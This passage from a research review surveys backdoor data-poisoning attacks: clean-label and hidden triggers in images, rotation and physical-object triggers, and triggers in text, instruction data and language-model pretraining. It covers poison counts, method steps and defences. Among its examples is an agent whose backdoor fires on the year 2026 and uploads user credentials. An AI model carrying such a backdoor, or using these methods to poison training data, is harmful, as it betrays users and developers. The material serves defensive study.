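WaNet's attacker controls the whole training process, although Abbasi and colleagues list the attack under dataset poisoning. Nguyen and Tran used this control to apply random warps to a further 20% of images while keeping their correct labels, so that the model would respond only to the chosen warp. Without this step, the backdoor still worked well, but the model learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping, and a standard detection tool could find the backdoor. An attacker who only supplies data could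 submit both kinds of image, but would have to supply about 30% of the training set.

An earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran uses another network to generate a different trigger for each image. It also falls outside pure data poisoning because, as Li and colleagues note, it requires control over the training loss.

### Why hiding usually costs poison

A white square in a fixed position is the same in every poisoned image and absent from nearly every clean one, so a model can learn it from a few examples. A faint pattern is harder to distinguish from the ordinary contents of the same pixels. Each example therefore contributes less to the model's response, and the attacker must add more examples or use a larger trigger at test time.

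Chen and colleagues' results show that more poisoned images can compensate for a fainter training trigger. Halving the training trigger's opacity from 20% to 10% and doubling the poisoned images from 115 to 230 left the success rate almost unchanged at test opacities of 20% and 50%, as the linear theory predicts when poison is scarce and the test trigger stays the same. At a test opacity of 10%, however, the fainter training trigger had a higher success rate for every number of poisoned images. This fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that a large training trigger can make a small test trigger less effective.

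When the trigger of the 2026 attack *IU* had to meet a stricter PSNR limit, the changes became harder to see and the attack success rate fell.

A trigger that differs from image to image is also harder to learn, because the model must learn what the versions have in common and each example shows only one of them. This may help explain why reflections needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%, while Chen and colleagues' fixed patterns needed about 0.02%. However, the reflection attack also kept its labels correct, which makes a backdoor harder to learn, so the difference can't be attributed to variation alone.

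FTrojan and Feng and colleagues' faint computed trigger, which needed only five images, are important exceptions. Both suggest that the number of poisoned images needed depends less on whether people can see a trigger than on whether it resembles ordinary variation in the data. The number also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing face-recognition network, 11 images with the random pattern gave 99.9% success at a test opacity of 50%. The cartoon needed 1,154 images to reach 93% success at 20% opacity.

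### What human reviewers catch

Nguyen and Tran asked 40 people to judge whether images were genuine. Someone guessing at random would pass half of the triggered images.

| Trigger | Triggered images passed as genuine | Clean images judged to be poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% |

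People caught almost all the blended pictures and reflections, although both methods had been presented as hard to notice. They caught the openly visible patch less often. They also caught WaNet most of the time, although the paper's subtitle includes the word "imperceptible".

These results would be less helpful to someone checking a real dataset. If 100 of 10,000 images were warped, a reviewer who performed as well as these participants would catch 61 of them but also reject about 1,720 clean images. With patches, the reviewer would catch 91 and reject about 600 clean images. The reviewer would probably do better after noticing that the same patch keeps appearing, but a slight warp offers no such clue.

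More recent triggers are harder to find. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on developers who enlarge a small dataset with AI-generated images. The attack changes an image's internal representation partway through generation, and the remaining steps smooth over the traces. The researchers told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like and showed them groups of five images, one of them poisoned. Participants picked the wrong image 80.2% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from random guessing.

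The result may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because generated images already contain flaws that can mask a trigger. The attack also used a large share of the target class's images, 20%, and its success rate ranged from 98% on a subset of CIFAR-10 to 40% on a dataset with 196 kinds of car. Xiang and colleagues adjusted six older attacks until they too were invisible, and none averaged more than 26% success across the six datasets. Some of these failures may be due to the requirement that labels stay correct and to the small datasets, three of which started with only 100 images per class.

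How a test presents the images also matters. In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw clean and poisoned images side by side and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. High ratings show that the change is small, but a reviewer normally has no clean copy and must judge whether a single image looks odd. A reflection could score low in the side-by-side test and still look ordinary to someone who is not looking for it.

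A developer can examine the trained model instead of the data. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, generated adversarial examples for a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier. In their user study, people could easily tell from these images that the classifier had a backdoor. A trigger that passes every check of the training data may still be discovered this way.

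### Triggers in text

An attacker cannot change a word by a small ε. Readers can see the new word, so a text trigger has to look as if it belongs there.

The simplest trigger is a rare string of letters. Clean text hardly ever contains it, so a model can learn it from few examples, but it looks out of place. In a short passage, a high perplexity can reveal it. Suppose a review of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 30 and the attacker inserts a token with a probability of one in a million. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 49. In a document of 1,000 tokens with the same initial perplexity, the same insertion raises it only to 30.3. A filter could check each token separately, but it would also flag names, typing errors and product codes.

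A fixed phrase can be fluent, but a search for phrases that many examples share may still find it. To avoid repeated wording, the attacker can use a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. For instance, the attacker might rewrite every poisoned sentence to begin with the same kind of clause, or in the style of an old religious text. However, the rewriting can sound forced or change the meaning, and ordinary text may contain the same structure or style and set off the backdoor by accident. The model also has to learn what many different sentences have in common, so these triggers should need more poisoned examples than a fixed string, just as varying triggers do in images.

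Dates are among the least conspicuous triggers because many documents and prompts already contain one. Muhamed and colleagues used a date in the prompt as a trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent responded to the year 2026 by running a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Someone reading the conversation might well question that command, but would have no reason to suspect that the year triggered it.

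## Poisoned examples with correct labels

A developer can detect a poisoned image by its plainly wrong label, even if the trigger is invisible. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images carried a trigger and a false label. A false label should give an image a high loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would usually contain at most one.

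A clean-label attacker avoids this problem by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class.

### Why the simple version fails

Turner and colleagues first tried the BadNets attack using only correctly labeled poisoned images. Even with 1,250 of them, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images made the attack very effective on the same dataset.

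Correctly labelled examples are a weak way to teach a model the trigger because a classifier learns little from examples it already classifies well. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label, and training on an example raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the target class is "bird" and the model already recognises a bird with p = 0.99, then 1 − p is only 0.01, and adding a trigger to the picture changes little. A truck with the trigger and the label "bird" might have p = 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. The trigger is also the only thing in that picture that could explain the label.

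The simple version works with enough poison. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that it had to poison about 70% of the target class, or 3,500 images, to exceed 90% success on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%, and a developer comparing accuracy across classes would notice the drop. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, the model relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified every image of the class that lacked it.

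### Making the picture harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues used two methods to make the poisoned images harder to classify from their content, so that the model would need the trigger.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. The attacker searches for the lists z₁ and z₂ that best reproduce an image from the target class and an image from another class, then generates a mixture:

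x = G( (1 − τ)·z₁ + τ·z₂ )

(The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its pictures match the version here.) At τ = 0.2, the paper's chosen setting, the image still looks like the target class.

The other way uses an adversarial perturbation. The attacker takes a separate, already trained model and looks for the small change that most increases its loss on the correct label y:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

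Turner and colleagues used ε = 300 in the l2 norm, which is a change of about 5 per value on a 0–255 scale if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In both methods, the attacker's last change to the image is to add the trigger, a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern in the corner. The attacker keeps the original label.

Perturbed images were more effective than GAN mixtures. With 75 perturbed images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack exceeded 50% success for half of the target classes. A test with random noise suggests that the GAN images were less effective because they were rather blurry. A little noise in the poisoned images helped the attack, but a lot harmed it. When an image has hardly any content left, the model needs only a weak association between the trigger and the target class to classify it, and that association is too weak to override the clear content of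 an ordinary test image.

Turner and colleagues also checked that the model was relying on the trigger. Its loss on the poisoned images was low during training, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout.

These models were trained from scratch, and the attacker in the main experiments knew the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data. An attacker who had a different kind of network and a similar dataset could still plant the backdoor, but with less success. Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners solved the problem, and augmentation then improved the attack, perhaps because it made the images harder to learn.

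### Matching the features of a triggered image

In the attack above, the training images still contain the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) removes it from them. The victim downloads a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. The input to that layer is features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image. The attacker can therefore make an image that looks like one class to a person but has features like those of another class.

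Suppose that the attacker wants pictures of a school bus with a secret patch to pass as pictures of a dog:

1. Paste the patch at random places on pictures of buses.
2. Take pictures of dogs and pair each one with the patched bus whose features are closest.
3. Change each dog picture slightly to bring its features closer to those of its partner, without moving any colour value by more than ε = 16 out of 255.
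4. Repeat with new buses and new patch positions, so that the result does not depend on one picture or one place.
5. Publish the altered dogs with the label "dog".

The attacker minimises ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², where f computes the features, z is the altered dog image and s̃ is the patched bus image. The last layer then learns to classify features typical of a patched bus as "dog", although the victim's data contain no patched bus.

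To that layer, this is a dirty-label attack. That would explain why Saha and colleagues needed hardly more poison than BadNets. They trained classifiers to tell two ImageNet classes apart, with 800 clean images of the target class, and obtained these success rates:

| Poisoned images | BadNets, false labels | Hidden trigger, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 40% |
| 100 | 58% | 56% |
| 200 | 73% | 70% |
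| 400 | 78% | 79% |

Success rose only from 54% to 58% when the perturbation budget ε increased from 8 to 32. Patch size mattered far more. The attack succeeded 37% of the time with a patch 15 pixels wide and 88% of the time with one 60 pixels wide, although the larger patch sometimes covered the object.

The method works well only if the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor and the victim leaves it largely unchanged. In a separate test that matched features from an earlier layer, the success rate fell from 50% to 35% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. The attack hardly works on models trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) measured an average success rate of 4% with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

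Souri and colleagues also measured 4% for Turner and colleagues' attack, under the same limit of 16 on every colour value. This probably understates the older attack's strength, because they had to make its trigger more transparent to meet the limit. Turner and colleagues had limited only the total perturbation and used a visible trigger in their basic tests.

### Matching gradients

A model trained from scratch has no fixed features for the attacker to imitate. Sleeper Agent instead imitates the changes that training makes to the weights. At each step, training moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. The attacker calculates two gradients:

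- g_adv, from patched images of the source class with the attacker's label, which would teach the backdoor directly
- g_train, from slightly altered images of the target class with their correct labels

The attacker then adjusts the altered images to minimise

1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ · ‖g_adv‖)

This is zero when both gradients point in the same direction. Training on correctly labelled images then changes the model in roughly the same way as training on mislabelled, patched ones.

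The gradients depend on the weights, which the attacker cannot know, so Souri and colleagues compute them on a substitute model. They poison the target-class images that have the largest gradients, and pause four times to retrain the substitute on the poisoned data, because otherwise the images would suit a model that had seen only clean data. Selection and retraining together raised the success rate from 34% to 85%.

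The attack needs access to the training data but not the victim's architecture. These are its results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, for a substitute of the same architecture:

| Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 72% |
| 400 | 81% |
| 500 | 85% |

When the substitute was a ResNet-18 and the victim a different network, the attack succeeded only about 30% of the time with 500 images. Using several substitutes of other architectures raised the average success rate to 54%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned (about 640), the attack succeeded 44% of the time. Results also varied widely between pairs of classes, and each backdoor works only on the one source class the attacker prepared it for.

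### A trigger that resembles the target class

The attacks so far start with an arbitrary trigger and work to connect it to the target class. Narcissus computes a trigger that already fits the class. Adding it to a bird should make a model more confident that it sees a bird. The method has four steps:

1. Train a substitute model on public images of a related kind, then briefly on some images of the target class. For an attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used public images whose classes did not overlap with the victim's.
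2. Find a single pattern δ that minimises the total loss Σ L(f(x + δ), t) over the available images x of the target class t, with no value of δ above 16 out of 255.
3. Add δ to a few images of the target class and leave their labels alone.
4. At test time, multiply the pattern by three, so that it changes values by up to 48, and add it to any image.

Turner and colleagues weaken the real content of an image so that the model will rely on the trigger. Narcissus leaves the content intact and makes the trigger another typical feature of the class, which training encourages the model to learn anyway. The attacker doesn't need images from the victim's other classes or knowledge of the victim model's architecture. In tests of three architectures, with each used as the substitute model against each as the victim, attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

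Zeng and colleagues compared the attacks with the same number of poisoned images each, on models they trained from scratch or fine-tuned with standard augmentation:

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig faces, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | 88.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| BadNets | Correct | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Blended pattern | False | 78.0% | 30.2% | 0.5% |
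| Blended pattern | Correct | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Hidden Trigger | Correct | 4.9% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 6.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% |

The poisoned images make up 0.05% of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 0.024% of PubFig. These small amounts suit Narcissus better than its rivals, most of which were originally tested with far more poison. Sleeper Agent, for example, had reached only a 25% attack success rate with twice as many poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The figures for Sleeper Agent and Hidden Trigger also cover only one source class, which is an easier task.

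A pattern computed to look like the target class might also fool an unpoisoned model. The comparison includes a clean CIFAR-10 model, on which the success rate was 0.4%. If that rate was measured with the Narcissus pattern, nearly all of the attack's success came from the 25 poisoned images.

The pattern contains strong high-frequency traces, and a detector that looks for them found every triggered image. Zeng and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 59% by restricting the pattern to low frequencies. They tested that version with 400 poisoned images instead of 25, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

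### How much a larger perturbation helps

In *Sleeper Agent*, attack success depended strongly on the perturbation budget. With 500 poisoned images, it rose from 37% at ε = 8 to 63% at ε = 12 and 85% at ε = 16. Souri and colleagues tested this because people can sometimes see changes that researchers call imperceptible, so the result at ε = 8 may be the most realistic.

In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to produce a different trigger for each image. On images of the target class, the trigger is meant to hide the content from the victim's model, as in Turner and colleagues' attack. On all other images, it is meant to push the model towards the target label. Another part of the loss keeps the changes hard to see.

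The victim in this case fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-18 that the attacker also has, on a set of ten ImageNet classes. Luo and colleagues also applied the triggers to a clean model, which shows how much of the success the poison accounts for:

| ε (out of 255) | Success on the clean model | Success on the poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 36% | 13 points |
| 15 | 42% | 85% | 44 points |
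| 20 | 43% | 89% | 46 points |
| 25 | 46% | 95% | 50 points |
| 30 | 41% | 99% | 58 points |

Much of the attack is therefore an ordinary adversarial perturbation that needs no backdoor. The poison adds little at ε = 10, and most of its effect appears by ε = 15. The 5% poisoning rate amounts to about half of one class, since all the poisoned images come from one class of ten. Luo and colleagues did not test models trained from scratch.

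An attacker can get around part of this limit by using a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, as Chen and colleagues did. Turner and colleagues trained models on a trigger that changed pixel values by only 16. Wherever this faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible version succeeded almost always. Training with the faint trigger still required at least 300 poisoned images, compared with 75 for a visible one. Narcissus also uses a stronger trigger at test time. The patches in Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent never appear in the training data, so they can be as bright as the attacker likes.

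The two triggers can even be different patterns. *Lilith* (2026) describes backdoors that are trained on one trigger but respond to a family of them. A developer who finds the training trigger and tests only that one could miss others that activate the backdoor.

### Whether correct labels always need more poison

Recent papers still treat it as a general rule that correct labels weaken a backdoor. *HalluProbe* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones but harder to detect.

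With a fixed trigger, poisoned images appear to be much less effective when their labels are correct. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, 25 images with a BadNets trigger gave 88% attack success with false labels and 3% with correct ones. Reaching 90% with correct labels took about 3,500 images, or 140 times as many. The pattern was the same for a smooth, low-frequency trigger, where 400 images gave 90% success with false labels and 13% with correct ones.

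The rule fails when the attacker can choose the trigger or knows the victim's model. Narcissus outperformed both dirty-label attacks on all three datasets, and Hidden Trigger roughly matched BadNets with equal numbers of poisoned images. But Narcissus had an advantage unrelated to labels, because it computed its trigger while the dirty-label attacks used arbitrary ones. A fairer comparison is with the trigger that Feng and colleagues computed for mislabelled images, which needed only five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, while Narcissus used 25. Zeng and colleagues did not report the smallest number that would work for Narcissus, and the two attacks differ in other ways, so this is only a rough indication that false labels still reduce the number of poisoned images needed when both attackers optimise their triggers.

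Correct labels therefore make poisoning harder, but an attacker can make up for much of the difficulty with computing time and knowledge instead of more poisoned images. Narcissus requires only modest knowledge. Someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition dataset already has images of one target class. Sleeper Agent requires the whole training set, which is realistic for a public dataset but not for one that a company assembles from many users.

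### Correct labels in text classification

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines clean labels the same way for text as for images. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) also requires poisoned texts to resemble the rest of the data.

Poisoned examples that hide the trigger can still be mislabelled, as an early attack on text shows. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a sentiment classifier treat any sentence that mentions a certain James Bond film as positive. They took negative sentences about the film, labelled them "positive", and replaced one token at a time until no token of the film's title remained. They chose each replacement by estimating how a training step on the new sentence would affect the model's response to the title.

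With 50 such sentences in a training set of 67,439, the attack succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 100% when the sentences included the title. A developer who searched for the title would find none of the concealed sentences. But a reader could still object to them, since one that is labeled "positive" ends by calling something "a big fat waste of time". Many are also ungrammatical, but this is of limited help in finding them. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training sentences by perplexity, they had to inspect 622 to find 18 of the 50.

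Turner and colleagues found that a classifier can ignore the trigger when poisoned examples keep their correct labels. For example, it can learn the label "positive" from the other words in a glowing film review. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy address this by selecting texts that are already hard to classify, rather than rewriting texts to make them harder. They train a substitute model and add the trigger to the target-class texts that it scores as least likely to belong to that class.

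Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, with 2% of the data poisoned, this raised the average success rate from 42% for random selection to 68%. The gain varied widely. For inserted nonsense words in IMDB reviews, success on BERT rose from 7% to 94%, but for a biblical writing style in short film reviews it rose only from 28% to 31%. The average somewhat exaggerates the benefit because it includes a random-selection run with 0% attack success in which the classifier was right on 49.9% of clean texts, no better than chance.

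This selection may also make the poisoned examples easier to notice. The texts that a good classifier gets most wrong probably include sarcastic, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, and a developer who reviews high-loss examples would look at these texts first.

### Correct labels in instruction data and pretraining

Instruction data pair each request with a response, which serves as the label. Since a request can have many acceptable responses, researchers disagree about what makes one clean. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) requires the outputs to be correct and valid, and assumes an attacker who can add 50 to 500 examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) requires only that responses be meaningful and grammatical. This looser standard allows a fluent answer that promotes a product, or a polite refusal of a harmless request. Such responses would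 not look like errors in the data, but they teach the model behavior its developer does not want.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) distinguishes clean labels, where the attacker keeps the original response, from benign labels, where the attacker replaces it with a harmless expression of agreement. The poisoned examples contain no harmful answers, so a filter that searches responses for dangerous content would miss them. After training, the trigger still makes the model produce unsafe answers. The attack needed about 50 poisoned examples, and this threshold stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. That is a low count for data without harmful responses, but the developer could catch the examples by checking whether agreement was the right response to each request.

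Pretraining text has no separate labels, so an attacker only has to hide the trigger and the behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) hid both by using gradients to compute texts that taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did no worse on standard benchmarks. Bouaziz and colleagues propose the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone has trained a model on their data. An attacker could use the same method, and searching the corpus for the prompt or the response would not reveal the poisoning.

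## Triggers defined by meaning, movement or combination

A fixed patch or phrase is easy for a model to learn, but also easy for a developer to block once found. Complex triggers are harder to block. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Mithridates paper counts them as one aspect of functionality, along with backdoors whose output varies with the input. A complex trigger is a rule that many different inputs can satisfy, such as "the sign is tilted" or "these two people are in the same photograph". The model has to learn the rule from examples, and if a simpler rule fits the same examples, it may well learn that one instead.

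### Patterns that change place and form

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) varied the trigger's pattern and position. In the simplest version, the attacker fills a small square with new random pixel values for each image and pastes it in one of four places. A defender who finds one triggered image can't use its pattern to search for the others. If a filter rejects an image, the attacker can try again with a new pattern.

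Two other versions generate the patterns with a neural network that trains together with the victim's model, so the attacker must control the training. In one of them, the network also receives the attacker's target label and produces a pattern for that label.

All three versions succeeded about 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces, with little loss of clean accuracy, but they used a lot of poisoned data. Salem and colleagues tried poisoning 10% to 50% of the MNIST training data with the label-specific version, which needed 30% for full success. An attacker who trains the pattern generator beforehand on other images only has to poison the data. Poisoning about 10% of it, or roughly 6,000 digits, was then enough. Salem and colleagues report no results below 10%, so the minimum could be smaller.

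The triggers also vary less than the word "dynamic" suggests. Raising the number of possible locations to 16 made no difference on CIFAR-10, but when the square could go anywhere, both clean accuracy and attack success dropped sharply. When the generator created its own patterns for MNIST, they were nearly identical until Salem and colleagues added randomness. They attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset, but it would also be expected if a repeated pattern is the easiest kind to teach.

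The variation helped against some defences. One, Februus, cuts out the part of an image that most influences the model and fills in the gap. It reduced the success of a fixed trigger to 0.25%, but the moving triggers still worked 72% to 82% of the time. Another defence trains classifiers to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and 49 of 50 such classifiers still caught the random-pattern backdoor. Salem and colleagues made the label-specific version evade all but one of the 50 by training the model against a similar detector, which an attacker who can only supply data can't do.

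### Turning the whole picture

*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses rotation as the trigger, which adds nothing to the image. Wu and colleagues rotated pictures of traffic signs and gave them a false label. At test time, an attacker only has to turn the sign. They preferred rotation to resizing because a sign's apparent size changes as a car approaches, while its angle stays about the same. Nearly all signs in the training data are upright, and image classifiers don't automatically treat a tilted sign like an upright one.

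Ordinary software leaves black triangles in the corners of a rotated image, and a model could learn those instead of the rotation. Wu and colleagues avoided this by rotating larger photographs and cropping them afterwards. They then added the poisoned images to 39,211 pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, all labelled as a 20 km/h speed limit:

| Signs that set off the backdoor | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Success at 15° | Success at 45° | Success at 90° |
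|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 4 | 0.01% | 15% | 69% | 65% |
| Stop signs | 10 | 0.025% | 57% | 79% | 86% |
| Stop signs | 20 | 0.05% | 66% | 90% | 92% |
| Any sign | 118 | 0.3% | 32% | 62% | 65% |
| Any sign | 396 | 1% | 58% | 81% | 81% |
| Any sign | 1,213 | 3% | 72% | 89% | 88% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The 15° trigger was the weakest, probably because many clean photographs are slightly tilted too.

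For similar success at 45°, a backdoor that works on any sign took roughly 30 to 60 times as many images as one that works only on stop signs. With 118, 396 and 1,213 images, it succeeded about as often as the stop-sign backdoor did with 4, 10 and 20. Spread evenly over 43 kinds of sign, however, the larger numbers come to about 3, 9 and 28 images per kind, which is close to the numbers for stop signs alone. The model may therefore have learned the tilted form of each sign almost separately, with little benefit from a general notion of tilt.

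Developers can rotate training images at random so that a model copes with tilted signs. In the test with ten poisoned stop signs, random rotations of up to 45° in either direction removed the backdoor at 15°, 30° and 45°. But random rotation also turns the poisoned images, which can shift the backdoor to other angles instead of removing it. In the version of the attack for any sign, a backdoor trained at 30° stopped working there and started working between 65° and 80°. Random rotations through the full circle removed the backdoor at every angle. Wu and colleagues warn that this usually lowers clean accuracy, and a rotation can change a traffic sign's meaning, for instance from a left turn to a right turn.

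The attack also worked on a real stop sign, which the researchers rotated using a phone's level app and photographed 30 times at each angle. With 20 poisoned images, the model misread the sign 94% of the time at 45° and 52% at 15°.

### Objects in front of the camera

An attacker who wears or holds the trigger doesn't need access to the digital image, but the model has to recognise the object from different angles, in different light and on different people. Chen and colleagues had mixed results with real glasses. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured stickers, white tape, two temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings.

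The attacks needed to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, which was only about 75 to 140 photographs because the clean training set had about 430. At 25%, six of the seven trigger objects worked at least 98% of the time on one network and 81% to 100% of the time on two others. The earrings worked only 69% of the time on the first network and reduced its clean accuracy to 92%.

The earrings failed because people wear them away from the centre of the face, which face-recognition models mostly rely on. When Wenger and colleagues moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. They had retrained only the last two layers of existing networks, so a model trained from scratch might learn to use the edges of the picture more.

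In a more realistic test, the attacker contributed pictures of ten people to a dataset that also contained 65 public figures, and tried to pass as one of the public figures. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the contributed pictures. The sunglasses worked every time, the stickers 85% of the time and the tape 68%. The attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because models trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

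Backdoors triggered by everyday objects are harder to find because the objects share many features with clean images. Wenger and colleagues tried a defence that separates poisoned training images by the neurons they activate, but it caught only about half of them and wrongly flagged most of the clean ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) instead searches the trained model for the object. In tests, its five best guesses included the true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

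### Two ordinary things together

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, went further by building the trigger only from things the model already recognises. The backdoor fires when two of them appear together. For example, a face-recognition model identifies person A and person B correctly in separate photographs but labels a photograph of both as person C. Both people are part of the model's normal input, so blocking either one would make no sense.

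When a trigger combines two things, the model has to learn that neither is enough alone. To make poisoned examples, Lin and colleagues joined halves of two images, or cut a face out of one photograph and pasted it into another. This left a visible edge, which the model learned. On CIFAR-10, the attack aimed to have an aeroplane combined with a car labelled "bird". It succeeded 98% of the time, but a scanner that searches models for triggers reconstructed the trigger as a straight line.

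To prevent this, they added "mixed samples", which combine two images of the same class and keep the correct label. These samples teach the model to ignore the edge between the combined images. The attack's success rate fell to 81%, but the scanner no longer found the backdoor. The attacker therefore has to supply correctly labeled examples as well as mislabeled ones, and in these experiments the mixed samples made up nearly half of the training data.

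| Task | Trigger | Poisoned examples per pass | Share of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Aeroplane and car | 5,000 | 9% | 81% |
| Traffic signs | Two kinds of sign | 820 | 2.3% | 86% |
| Faces | Two people | 467 | 0.08% | 86% |
| News topics | World news and sport | 12,000 | 9% | 89% |

These counts understate the amount of poison used, because Lin and colleagues made new poisoned and mixed examples for every pass through the data. They also added a term to the loss function. An attacker would need control of the training to do either.

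Their attack on object detectors comes closer to pure data poisoning. Public datasets contain many photographs of people holding umbrellas over their heads, so Lin and colleagues used these photographs unaltered and labelled the combination of person and umbrella "traffic light". Across several such triggers on one large dataset, they used an average of 836 poisoned photographs, or 0.7% of the data. For the umbrella trigger, the detector scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections, slightly better than the 0.73 it reached with pasted images. The attack needed no mixed samples because natural photographs have no pasted edges for the detector to learn.

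Lin and colleagues tried two scanners on CIFAR-10 models, and both missed the composite backdoor. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that a later detector flagged it on the same dataset.

### Triggers that other people supply

A semantic trigger is a feature that already occurs in some unaltered inputs, such as a name in a text or an unusual colour of car. The attacker doesn't have to modify the input at test time, and people who don't know about the backdoor can activate it. But the feature must be rare. The main task and the backdoor task have different correct outputs for inputs that contain it, so a common trigger would noticeably reduce clean accuracy.

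Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated this with film reviews. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the model rate a review as positive whenever it mentioned Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time. For the poisoned examples, they replaced a random part of a review with his name and labelled the result "positive".

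Backdoor accuracy rose from 53% to 98%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. The unpoisoned model scored 53% presumably because about half of the reviews were favourable. The backdoor also worked on unaltered real reviews, including one whose writer complained that even Ed Wood could have made a better film.

This attack changed the training code, not the stored data. Malicious code in the loss computation created poisoned reviews during training and automatically balanced the two tasks. The experiment therefore gives no poisoning rate and little evidence of how much data a poisoner would need.

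A name probably needs few poisoned examples to work as a trigger. In Wallace and colleagues' attack, which used data alone, 50 sentences containing a film's title were enough. A name may carry meaning for readers, but to the model it is a fixed string like any other. Semantic triggers should need more poisoned examples when the feature has no fixed form, as with the combinations of news topics in Lin and colleagues' attack.

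### Secret conditions

If a backdoor responds to a rule and the attacker can keep producing new triggers that fit it, the defender needs to know the rule, because blocking triggers one at a time won't stop the attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether an attacker could plant a rule that works like a digital signature, which its owner can produce easily but nobody else can work out.

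If a trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, an attacker cannot plant a rule that a defender would be unable to learn to detect. Training on those examples produces a model that shows the backdoor behaviour only on inputs containing the trigger, so the model itself is a test for the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate test. The defender would fail if the rule were too hard to learn from examples, but poisoning could not plant such a rule.

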